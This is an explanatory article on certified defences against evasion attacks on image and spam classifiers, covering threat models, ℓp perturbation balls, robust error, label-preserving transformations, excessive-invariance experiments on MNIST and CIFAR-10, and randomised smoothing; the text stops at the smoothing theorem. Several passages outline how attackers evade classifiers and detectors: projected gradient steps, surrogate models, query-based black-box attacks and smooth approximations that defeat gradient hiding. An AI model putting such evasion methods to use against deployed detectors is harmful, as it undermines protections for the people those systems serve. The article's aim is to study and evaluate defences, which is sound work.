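# Certified defences against evasion attacks: label-preserving input transformations, added noise and the cost in accuracy

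## What an evasion attack is and how it is formalised

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. Spammers do this when they misspell words that would mark their messages as spam. Researchers do it by changing the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person cannot see the difference, but the classifier mislabels the object. A certified defence proves that, for a given input, no alteration within a stated set can change the classifier's prediction. Randomised smoothing, the most widely applicable certified defence, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them and returns the most frequent prediction.

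Some defences also transform the input before or after adding noise. They filter it, round it or project it onto fewer dimensions to try to remove the attacker's changes without altering the true class. Exactly what the attacker is allowed to do determines whether the proof still holds after this step and how much accuracy the full defence loses on unmodified inputs.

### Inputs, distances and perturbation sets

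A classifier f takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The numbers may be word counts in an email or colour intensities in an image; for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, d is typically 150,528. Training sets the classifier's parameters from labelled examples, and any input the classifier receives after training is a test input. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score.

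Here x′ is the altered input and δ = x′ − x is the alteration. Three measures of its size are common in the literature. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The three can differ greatly for the same alteration. If an attacker shifts each of the 150,528 numbers by a single grey level, which is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ size is about 0.004, the ℓ2 size about 1.5 and the ℓ1 size about 590. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore allows small changes to every coordinate, while a limit on the ℓ1 norm suits an attacker who makes large changes to a few.

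The perturbation set contains every altered version of x that the attacker may submit. It is usually a ball, meaning all x′ within distance ε of x in one of these norms.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The current reference for the vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, after training, when the attacker controls only the test input. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers with the model's parameters. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later submits test inputs containing it. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

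A certificate against evasion takes the trained classifier as given. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, the proof still holds, but it shows only that the corrupted classifier gives a stable answer.

Defences against evasion are either empirical or certified. An empirical defence is supported by the failure of known attacks against it. The best-known example is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Empirical defences as a group have a poor record. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposals that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than first reported, and NIST cites a paper by Tramèr and colleagues that got round 13. A certified defence is supported by a proof. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense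 with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, define it as a guarantee that no perturbation inside a stated boundary, typically an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball, can change the prediction. Since this holds for every attack inside the boundary, an attacker can only succeed with a perturbation outside it.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The idea developed in work on spam and fraud. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data source does not react to the data miner. They noted that spammers adapt to the filter, so its performance declines after deployment. A 2018 paper, also titled *Adversarial classification*, gives the example of fraudsters who notice that one huge transaction draws attention and switch to many small ones. It credits Dalvi and colleagues with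 treating the situation as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

Earlier work on such games assumed that the adversary has perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic. They studied how an adversary can learn just enough about a classifier to construct an attack on it, and gave efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, which they tested on spam data.

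*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gives the three-part description of an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. A small change to the threshold easily stops an attacker whose input only just crosses the decision boundary, so the sensible goal is an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the labels returned for chosen samples to the trained model. With limited knowledge, the attacker collects similar data elsewhere, trains a surrogate classifier on it and attacks the surrogate. The attacker can change only test data, up to a maximum distance from the original sample and within the limits of the domain. A spammer, for example, can alter only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement.

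Later work mostly refined this formalisation. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) represents the attacker's perfect knowledge as a triple of data, feature space and classifier, capability as a set of allowed modifications, and the goal as a function that scores the modified samples. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) divides attacks by goal into error-generic, where any wrong class will do, and error-specific, where the attacker needs a particular one. Most papers now call these untargeted and targeted attacks.

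In NIST's scheme, an attacker may aim to break down availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Evasion violates integrity, because the system keeps running but gives the answer the attacker wants. The scheme lists six capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data, control of source code, limits on labels, and query access. Ordinary evasion needs control of test data. The scheme also classifies attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, since NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

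### The smallest change and the largest loss

There are two standard ways to write the attacker's problem. One is to look for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ₚ over all permitted x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

In *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified defences, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe the minimum perturbation size as the distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction. They describe a certified radius as a proven lower bound on that distance.

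The alternative is to fix a budget ε and look for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here y is the true class and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from y. Attackers use the loss in place of the error because an error either happens or does not, so gradient methods have no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues formulated an early version of this problem with two classes, legitimate and malicious, and a score g that is high for malicious inputs. The attacker minimises g within a distance d_max of the starting sample.

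Current attacks still resemble their method of solving it. The method starts at the original sample, computes the gradient of g, and takes a step of fixed length in the opposite direction. If the step leaves the permitted ball, the method projects the sample back onto the ball's boundary. It repeats this process until the score stops falling. The descent can stall in a local minimum, or drift into regions where the training data were so sparse that the score means little. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a "mimicry" term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate ones, though this requires more modifications.

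Both problems have exact answers for a linear classifier. For example, a classifier with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5 has the score g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and it assigns class +1 when the score is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The input x = (3, 1) has score 9 + 4 − 5 = 8.

- In ℓ2, the quickest way down is straight against w, and each unit of distance lowers the score by ‖w‖₂ = 5. The boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6 away. The alteration is (−0.96, −1.28), which lands on (2.04, −0.28), where the score is exactly zero.
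- In ℓ∞, the attacker can move both coordinates by the full amount at once. Each unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so 8/7, about 1.14, is enough.
- In ℓ1, it pays to spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the heavier weight. The cost is 8/4 = 2.

Any further step, however small, changes the class to −1. With a fixed ℓ2 budget of ε = 1, the attacker can lower the score only to 8 − 5 = 3, so the class stays the same. With ε = 2, the attacker can lower it to 8 − 10 = −2, which changes the class. So 1.6 is the largest possible certified radius for this input.

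Images are so exposed because the same arithmetic applies across many coordinates. If a linear score had 150,528 weights of size 1, shifting every coordinate by one grey level in its unfavourable direction would change the score by about 590.

### Robust error

So far this concerns a single input. To judge a classifier, one averages over the data:

robust error at ε = the probability, for a random test input x with true class y, that some δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y.

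At ε = 0 this is the ordinary test error. Five test inputs for the linear classifier above show how it grows.

| Input | True class | Score | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | +1 | 8 | 1.6 |
| (2, 1) | +1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | −5 | 1.0 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | −2 | 0.4 |

The classifier gets (1, 0) wrong even without an attack, so its clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs it classifies correctly, is 4/5. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can also make it misclassify (1, 1), so robust error is 2/5. With ε = 1.2, only (3, 1) is still classified correctly, so robust error is 4/5.

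No such formula exists for deep networks. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing their robustness exactly is NP-hard in general, so in practice researchers compute bounds. Running an attack gives a lower bound on robust error, because the attack may have missed a change that works. Most empirical papers report that lower bound as if it were the robust error itself, which has made many defences look better than they were. One symptom is what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker, such as one who can see the model's internals. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so this result cannot be right and usually means that the attack algorithm got stuck.

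Certificates give an upper bound on robust error. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r, so robust error at r is at most one minus that share. This bound can also be loose because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the prediction may well stay constant in places outside the certified ball.

### A changed prediction and a wrong one

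The smallest-change problem and the robust error treat the input (1, 0) differently. The classifier wrongly puts it in class −1, and a change of just over 0.4 can correct the prediction. The smallest-change problem counts that correction as a successful attack because the predicted class changes, whereas the robust error already counts (1, 0) as an error without any change to the input.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions in common use. Let c(x) be the true class of x.

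- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x).
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The smallest-change problem uses the prediction-change definition, and robust error uses the corrupted-instance definition. The error-region definition is the most literal reading of "the classifier is wrong", but it is usually impossible to measure because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the three definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original input and no permitted change alters the true class.

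When those conditions fail, the gap can be large. Diochnos and colleagues study random strings of bits where the true class is positive exactly when certain bits are all 1. To apply their formulas to an example, suppose the true class depends on 5 bits, but the learned classifier predicts positive only when 100 bits, including those 5, are all 1. In a random string about half of the 100 are 0, so changing the prediction takes about 50 flips on average, and the classifier looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But making it wrong takes at most 6 flips. The attacker usually needs only to set the 5 relevant bits to 1, which makes the true class positive while the classifier still predicts negative. The opposite discrepancy also occurs. A classifier identical to the truth can never err, yet its robustness is still finite by the other two definitions, because an attacker who changes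 enough bits will succeed.

Diochnos and colleagues conclude that error region should be the default definition. Certificates use prediction change instead, because the proof concerns f alone. A certificate rules out a changed prediction, but showing that the prediction was right requires separate evidence, normally a labelled test set.

### The order of play

Whether the attacker or the defender moves first matters a great deal. If the attacker had to commit to a method before the defender built anything, the defender could train on samples of the attack or detect them by their statistics. Gilmer and colleagues observe that several methods for detecting attacked inputs make sense only if the attacker moves first. Carlini and Wagner let the attack depend on the detector and bypassed ten detection methods.

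Certified defences assume the order that is harsher for the defender, who goes first and discloses the classifier, the noise level and any fixed transformation of the input. The attacker then chooses x′ knowing all of this. If the defender places a fixed map T in front of the classifier f, the deployed system is f(T(x)), and the attacker maximises L on T(x + δ). If T is a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. NIST describes an attack of this type that got past several defences built on hiding the gradient. Random noise differs from a fixed map in that the attacker knows its distribution but not the particular draws.

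The defender then receives only x′, and without x it cannot subtract δ or measure its length. In published evaluations, researchers compute certified radii around clean test inputs whose labels they know, whereas a deployed system can only compute a radius around the input it receives, which may already be perturbed.

Both radii are useful because distance is symmetric. If the radius around the clean input x exceeds ε, every x′ the attacker may submit gets the same prediction as x. If the radius around the received input x′ exceeds ε, the clean input it came from would have got the same prediction as x′. The defender then knows that an attacker limited to ε did not change the prediction, but still does not know whether the prediction is correct.

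### How real attackers behave

Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that limiting an attacker to changes of size ε is unrealistic. They sort attackers by what they may submit, from tightest to loosest: a change that no human could detect, any change that preserves the content, any input that looks unsuspicious, any input that carries a required payload, and any input at all. They then look for real cases. People who restream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Spammers build an image from scratch around their advertisement, so there is no clean original to stay close to. Someone holding a stolen phone may show anything to its face-recognition lock. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of the tightest category, which is the one that small ℓp balls come closest to modelling.

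The most common example in the literature is a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which needs no machine learning and works every time, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Evidence since 2018 supports the same conclusion. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers also examined 4,600 web-page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had run an optimisation.

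Robustness within a small ball can fail against attackers who make larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, which was then the strongest defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they altered the background pixels without limit but left the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. In a cruder attack, with no access to the model, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

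They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model misclassifies one. Any defence that raises the error rate on clean inputs makes this attack easier, so losing clean accuracy weakens security as well as inconveniencing honest users.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees on this point in a signed passage. He argues that a deployed model will not face the same distribution of inputs as the training and test data, and that errors an attacker can easily find and repeat are more useful to them than errors that are merely common. He would weight the two kinds of error by how often an attacker is expected to be present. In his example, one defended model becomes preferable to an undefended one if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time.

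The criticism is sound for claims about security, but the formalism still has a narrower use. According to the paper, ℓp attacks began as a toy problem in which evaluation would be easy, because an input close enough to a labelled one can be assumed to keep its label, while a person would have to check the label of one farther away. A system that fails inside a small ℓp ball also fails against an attacker with more freedom. Passing inside the ball rules out one family of attacks, but not others such as cropping a video or masking a face.

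### Does a certificate make a system secure?

In a related criticism, Cullen and colleagues argued at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that certified guarantees may currently provide more "security theater" than security.

Cullen and colleagues begin by pointing out that attacked inputs can have certificates too. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and that distance exists whether or not the prediction is right. Their extreme case is a classifier that returns one class everywhere, with the same confidence, so that every input gets a worthless certificate. The premise is correct, but its force is limited in two ways. First, certified accuracy, the standard measure, counts only correct predictions, so the constant classifier scores badly. Second, distance is symmetric, so if the certified radius of an attacked input exceeds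 the attacker's budget, the clean original lies within that radius and gets the same prediction. Suppose the linear classifier above receives (1, 0), which it gets wrong with a radius of 0.4, from an attacker limited to 0.3. It would have got the clean original wrong too, so the attack did not cause the mistake. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction cannot change if the attacker's budget lies within the certified radius, but they deny that anyone running a real system knows the budget, and there is no mathematical reply to that objection.

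Another criticism of certificates is that they help attackers. An attacker who learns that the radius at x is 1.6 can skip any search within that distance and start at its edge. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only people with trusted access to the model should see certificates, and that using certificates at all may compromise security. Restricting access is easy. The stronger conclusion does not seem to hold for the white-box attacker that certified defences assume, since anyone with the full model can compute the radius themselves. Knowing the radius also does not create a new misclassification or bring an existing one closer to x. However, a published radius does help an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries.

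A certificate in one norm covers less than it appears to when the attacker works in another. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r in d dimensions has radius r/√d. For an ImageNet photograph √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.0026, less than one grey level. The usual ℓp guarantees cover almost no rotations or shifts of the image. The conversion between norms is explicit, so a defender can work out the coverage in advance, and Cullen and colleagues point to newer certificates for other norms and for edit distance between sequences. Each covers only one threat model, so an attacker who is free to choose can still pick a threat model that has no certificate.

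The paper mostly lists gaps in the work on testing and cost. Researchers evaluate certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) and ImageNet, and it is unclear how the results carry over to users' own data. A radius of 2 means little to a user who does not know whether other inputs lie that close. Comparisons of computing cost across the main families of methods are rare. The theorem behind a certificate holds for any input from any dataset, but the rate at which a system returns a correct answer with a usefully large radius may not carry over. An operator can measure that rate on their own labelled data. The computing costs are also fairly easy to outline. Smoothing needs many runs of the model for each input, but the runs are independent and need no more memory than the model itself. Methods that propagate bounds through the network layer by layer may need only one pass,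 but that pass takes so much time and memory that it restricts the size of the model.

Certified defences can also fail in their code, since a proof may not hold for a program that departs from it. Cullen and colleagues compare this to differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to protect personal data, where researchers found attacks that exploit floating-point rounding in implementations that looked correct. Smoothing also depends on random noise, so it could have similar flaws. This is an ordinary engineering problem, and the paper names OpenDP, an openly developed and checked library for differential privacy, as a model for solving it.

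The remaining objection is that certificates create false confidence, since an operator who hears "guaranteed" may drop other precautions. Cullen and colleagues consider two replies, that partial protection is still protection and that certificates are for now a tool for specialists who know what they mean. They respond that non-specialists will also read the claims, and that complacency could do more harm than the certificates prevent. This prediction about behaviour rests mainly on an analogy with privacy guarantees that became advertising material, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Their remedy is reasonable whether the effect is large or small. They want researchers to present certificates as limited assurances, each tied to a particular threat model, bound on the change and data distribution.

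## When a change preserves the label

A limit on the attacker's changes only makes sense if changes within the limit do not alter the true class. If an attacker could redraw a 3 as an 8 within the limit, the correct answer would become "8", and a classifier certified to keep answering "3" would be wrong.

Let c be the true labelling, the function that gives each input its correct class. A transformation T preserves the label of x if

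c(T(x)) = c(x).

This definition does not depend on the classifier f. For images, c is usually the label people would give, and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses human vision as its reference. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label, such as a digit smeared into grey. A change that moves an input into this class removes its label without giving it a new one.

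Attacks are assumed to preserve the label, meaning that every x + δ in the perturbation set has the same true class as x. If this assumption is false, an evaluation can count correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. A defender who filters or rounds each input before classifying it must also preserve the label, on attacked inputs as well as clean ones, because the system cannot distinguish them. If the transformation changes the class, the system makes mistakes even on inputs that nobody attacked.

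### Labels, predictions and information

A transformation T preserves the label of an input x if x and T(x) have the same true class. This is different from invariance of the prediction, f(T(x)) = f(x), which is a property of the classifier. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) studies classifiers that give the same answer to every rotated or shifted copy of an input, and enlarges the certified region to include those copies. The proof assumes only that the classifier is invariant, not that the copies share a true class. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is invariant even under a transformation that changes the true class by replacing the cat in an image with a dog.

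A transformation T can preserve information about the class without preserving the label. It does so if someone who sees only T(x) could in principle work out c(x). For example, turning every digit upside down changes some labels, because it swaps 6s and 9s, but a classifier trained on upside-down digits can still learn to predict the original class.

A map that preserves every label also preserves this information, because it never sends inputs from different classes to the same output. If T(x₁) = T(x₂), then c(x₁) = c(T(x₁)) = c(T(x₂)) = c(x₂). The upside-down digits show that the converse fails. A defender who retrains the classifier on transformed inputs therefore needs only the weaker property, that T preserves the information. If T turns an image into a list of measurements, the weaker property is the only one available, since nobody has defined the true class of such a list.

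A classifier needs to keep very little information about its input, as long as it keeps what distinguishes the classes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) found that the final scores of image classifiers held only a small part of what people use to tell the classes apart, so one could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's activations.

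### Hard cases

Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the input, the type of transformation and its size. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9, but an 8 stays an 8, and a 4 becomes something most readers would not call a digit. Tramèr and colleagues assumed that digits in images 28 pixels wide stay readable under rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 6 pixels, and then had people check this.

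Whether a change preserves the label also depends on the task. Mirroring turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign, but the label stays the same if the task is to say whether a photograph contains a road sign. If the task is to read words, mirroring turns "mood", in plain lower-case type, into "boom" and makes most other words unreadable.

Blur is harder to judge because its effect on the label depends on the classes. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, count blur, noise and compression as safe, meaning they keep the true label even when their ℓp size is large. This is reasonable for classes with distinctive shapes, but if the classes are two fabrics that differ only in their weave, a strong enough blur removes the difference. The damage can also be limited to one class, as when a filter on radio signals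 ruins one signal type and leaves the others intact.

Most work on evasion attacks judges the label by what a person would say on seeing the altered input, and by that standard the blur does not preserve the label. If the label instead depends on what was in front of the camera, the blurred photograph still shows linen, but the true class then depends on the history of the image, and no function of the pixels can recover it. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a picture that looks like a cat and may be the back of a dog. They replace the single true class with a probability for each class.

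Small changes can also alter the class. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that change has an ℓ2 size of at most √20, about 4.5. Raising 625 black background pixels to a dark grey of 0.2 is a larger change, with an ℓ2 size of 5, but people would still read the digit as a 3. Any ℓ2 limit that allows the grey background therefore also allows the change that turns the 3 into a 5.

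### All inputs or most inputs

If T preserves the label of every input, it causes no errors of its own: whenever f(T(x)) differs from c(x), f has misclassified T(x). If T changes the class of a share η of the inputs, then

P[f(T(x)) ≠ c(x)] ≤ P[f(T(x)) ≠ c(T(x))] + η.

For example, if the classifier f correctly classifies 95% of transformed inputs, judged by their class after the transformation, and the transformation T changes the class of 2% of inputs, then the whole system is right on at least 93% of clean inputs. This bound is an average, so it doesn't guarantee a correct result for any particular input.

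It is not enough for most changes in a ball to preserve the label, because an attacker searches for the exceptions. η must therefore be the share of test inputs whose ball contains at least one point of a different class. A certified accuracy of A then guarantees that the classifier is right throughout the ball on at least A − η of the inputs.

Exact preservation can be proved when a known rule determines the class. In the bit-string problem that Diochnos and colleagues study, only certain bits determine the label, so any map that leaves those bits unchanged preserves every label. Photographs have no such rule, so researchers ask people to classify them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six participants sorted attacked images into ten classes, and their mean accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. This is good evidence that the attacks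 preserve the label on most inputs. Such tests cannot establish that every label is preserved, since even 300 checks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

### Constancy and correctness

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same under a change, whether or not the change preserves the true label. For a smoothed classifier, it is computed from the noise level and how often the base classifier returns each class under noise. The true class affects neither, so the theorem would apply equally to a base classifier trained on shuffled labels. Certificates for rotations and other semantic changes have the same form. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) prove that the prediction stays the same and assume that a car rotated by 10 degrees is still a car.

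A classifier can easily keep its prediction constant by returning the same class for every input. Projecting inputs onto fewer dimensions can have a milder form of this effect, producing certified regions that are unbounded in some directions.

Reading a certificate as a guarantee of correctness takes three steps:

f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) = c(x′).

The certificate establishes the first equality, a labelled test set establishes the second, and label preservation establishes the third. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) separates them in the same way, treating robustness as "orthogonal to accuracy" until one adds an explicit assumption about labels.

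Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, define a separate measure of risk for each goal. "Constant in the ball" risk uses the corrupted-instance definition, f(x′) ≠ c(x), and "exact in the ball" risk uses the error-region definition, f(x′) ≠ c(x′). In their parity example, the class depends on whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true class. A classifier that always matches the true class therefore has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 but, at a radius of one bit, a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), once the radius covers the whole space, a classifier that gives one answer everywhere minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true function still minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

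*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends the constancy measure when a wide gap separates the classes, and the exactness measure when many inputs lie near the boundary.

### How a certificate can be too large

The case against large certificates is a short deduction.

1. A certificate proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.
2. The prediction at x is correct, so f(x) = c(x).
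3. Some x′ within distance r belongs to a different class, and not to the garbage class.
4. Therefore f(x′) ≠ c(x′), and the classifier is provably wrong at x′.

The first premise is a theorem and the second can be checked on a labelled test set, so the dispute is about the third. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a new class. The third premise means that r is at least ε*(x). Beyond ε*(x), a larger certificate for a correct prediction covers more inputs for which that prediction may be wrong.

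Certifying a smaller radius does not always solve the problem, because a norm rarely agrees with human judgement about which images are alike, as Tramèr and colleagues argue. Suppose some harmless change is larger than ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that alters the class of x. A radius below ε*(x) leaves that harmless change unprotected, and any radius large enough to include it also includes a change of class. A better distance is hard to find. If every input were closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another, one stored example per class would be enough to classify everything correctly, so finding such a distance is as hard as the original task.

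Too large a radius is worse than too small a one because it makes an error certain. Too small a radius only leaves inputs outside the ball unprotected, and the classifier may still label them correctly. A defender who wants to avoid provable mistakes should therefore choose the small radius.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for ℓp robustness makes classifiers more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction, a fault called excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues later measured it on MNIST, where many researchers at the time considered robust classification close to solved.

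For each of 100 test digits, a program took training digits of other classes, rotated and shifted them to fit, and moved the test digit towards a close match. One version limited the ℓ∞ norm of the change, and another tried to keep the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 size) low. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a class other than the original. All the evaluators agreed on the class of 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

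| Alteration | Share that changed the human label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

One model was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with the human label 12% of the time.

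These two figures follow almost directly from the table. A model that never changes its answer agrees with people only where they have not changed theirs, which is 100 − 37 = 63% in one case and 100 − 88 = 12% in the other. The results therefore depend more on the ball than on this particular model, and another model with the same certificate would have done about as badly. The bound A − η from above is 87 − 88, which is below zero, so the certificate guarantees nothing about correctness throughout the ball.

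A limit of 0.4 is extreme, however. At 0.5, a uniform mid-grey image lies in the ball around every digit, so a classifier certified on all those balls would have to give every digit the same answer. The effect was weaker at 0.3, though about a quarter of the handmade changes still worked. Among the automated changes at 0.4 that altered the human label, the undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while five robust models did so 8% to 27% of the time.

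Ordinary test accuracy can hide this fault, as Tramèr and colleagues show with a small artificial problem. The first feature is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1 and nearly always matches the class in the collected data, but is almost unrelated to it outside that data. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores very well, even against ℓ∞ changes of 0.99. But an attacker who may shift the first feature by more than ½ can change the true class without changing the prediction. MNIST has features like the second, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps identify 8s.

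### Later evidence and replies

Retraining reduces the problem on MNIST without removing it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found that ordinary adversarial training cut a network's accuracy on class-changing examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both types of attack at once gave 71.0% on class-changing examples and 79.0% on ordinary attacks. The labels had to come from people, because a standard network's clean accuracy fell to 7.9% when it was retrained using labels assigned by the algorithm that made the examples, compared with 95.0% when ten people supplied the labels.

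Class changes also occur at much smaller limits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 model with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, about 0.03. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered images, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same new class, but the benchmark still counted the model's answer as an error. The rest were too ambiguous to label.

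Only the first group, about 280 images or 2.8% of the test set, supports the third premise above. The share could be higher, because the attack targeted the network and nobody checked the images that the network classified correctly. It could also be lower, because there were so few labellers. Either way, it is far below the 88% on MNIST, and it seems fair to assume that most inputs keep their labels at this limit.

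Certified accuracy may have a ceiling, because when inputs from different classes lie within the permitted distance of each other, no classifier can keep its prediction constant over that distance and be right about both. Zhang and Sun estimate a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10, compared with the 62.84% achieved by 2023, but their estimate depends on how well the class distributions can be inferred from data.

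Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust classifiers often do not draw their boundaries where people do. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people about half the time on the images made with it. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match any given choice, so this shows only that none of the four stood out. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. There is even less evidence on larger changes, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness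 to small changes helps against large ones that should alter the prediction but do not.

Other researchers would replace the fixed ball. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes requiring the prediction to stay constant only as far from x as an ideal predictor's would. This removes the conflict between constancy and correctness, but nobody has the ideal predictor, so one cannot measure the loss directly from data. Muthukumar and colleagues use training examples to approximate the true boundary. They treat the directions from x towards examples of other classes as unsafe, and measure how far a change goes in any of those directions relative to the distance at which the class changes. On ImageNet, the resulting sets of allowed changes include heavy noise and blur but exclude changes of class. But these sets are only as reliable as the training examples that define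 them, and a certificate for such a set would still prove only that the prediction is constant.

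## How added noise produces a certificate

Randomised smoothing proves that a prediction is constant around an input without analysing the network. The proof uses only how often the network returns each class on noisy copies of the input. The distributions of noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so the class frequencies for one input limit how different they can be for the other.

The standard proof comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They credit Lecuyer and colleagues with an earlier guarantee, which used inequalities from differential privacy and gave a much smaller radius for the same votes.

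### The theorem

The base classifier f can be any function that assigns a class to an input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(x + ε) = c], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

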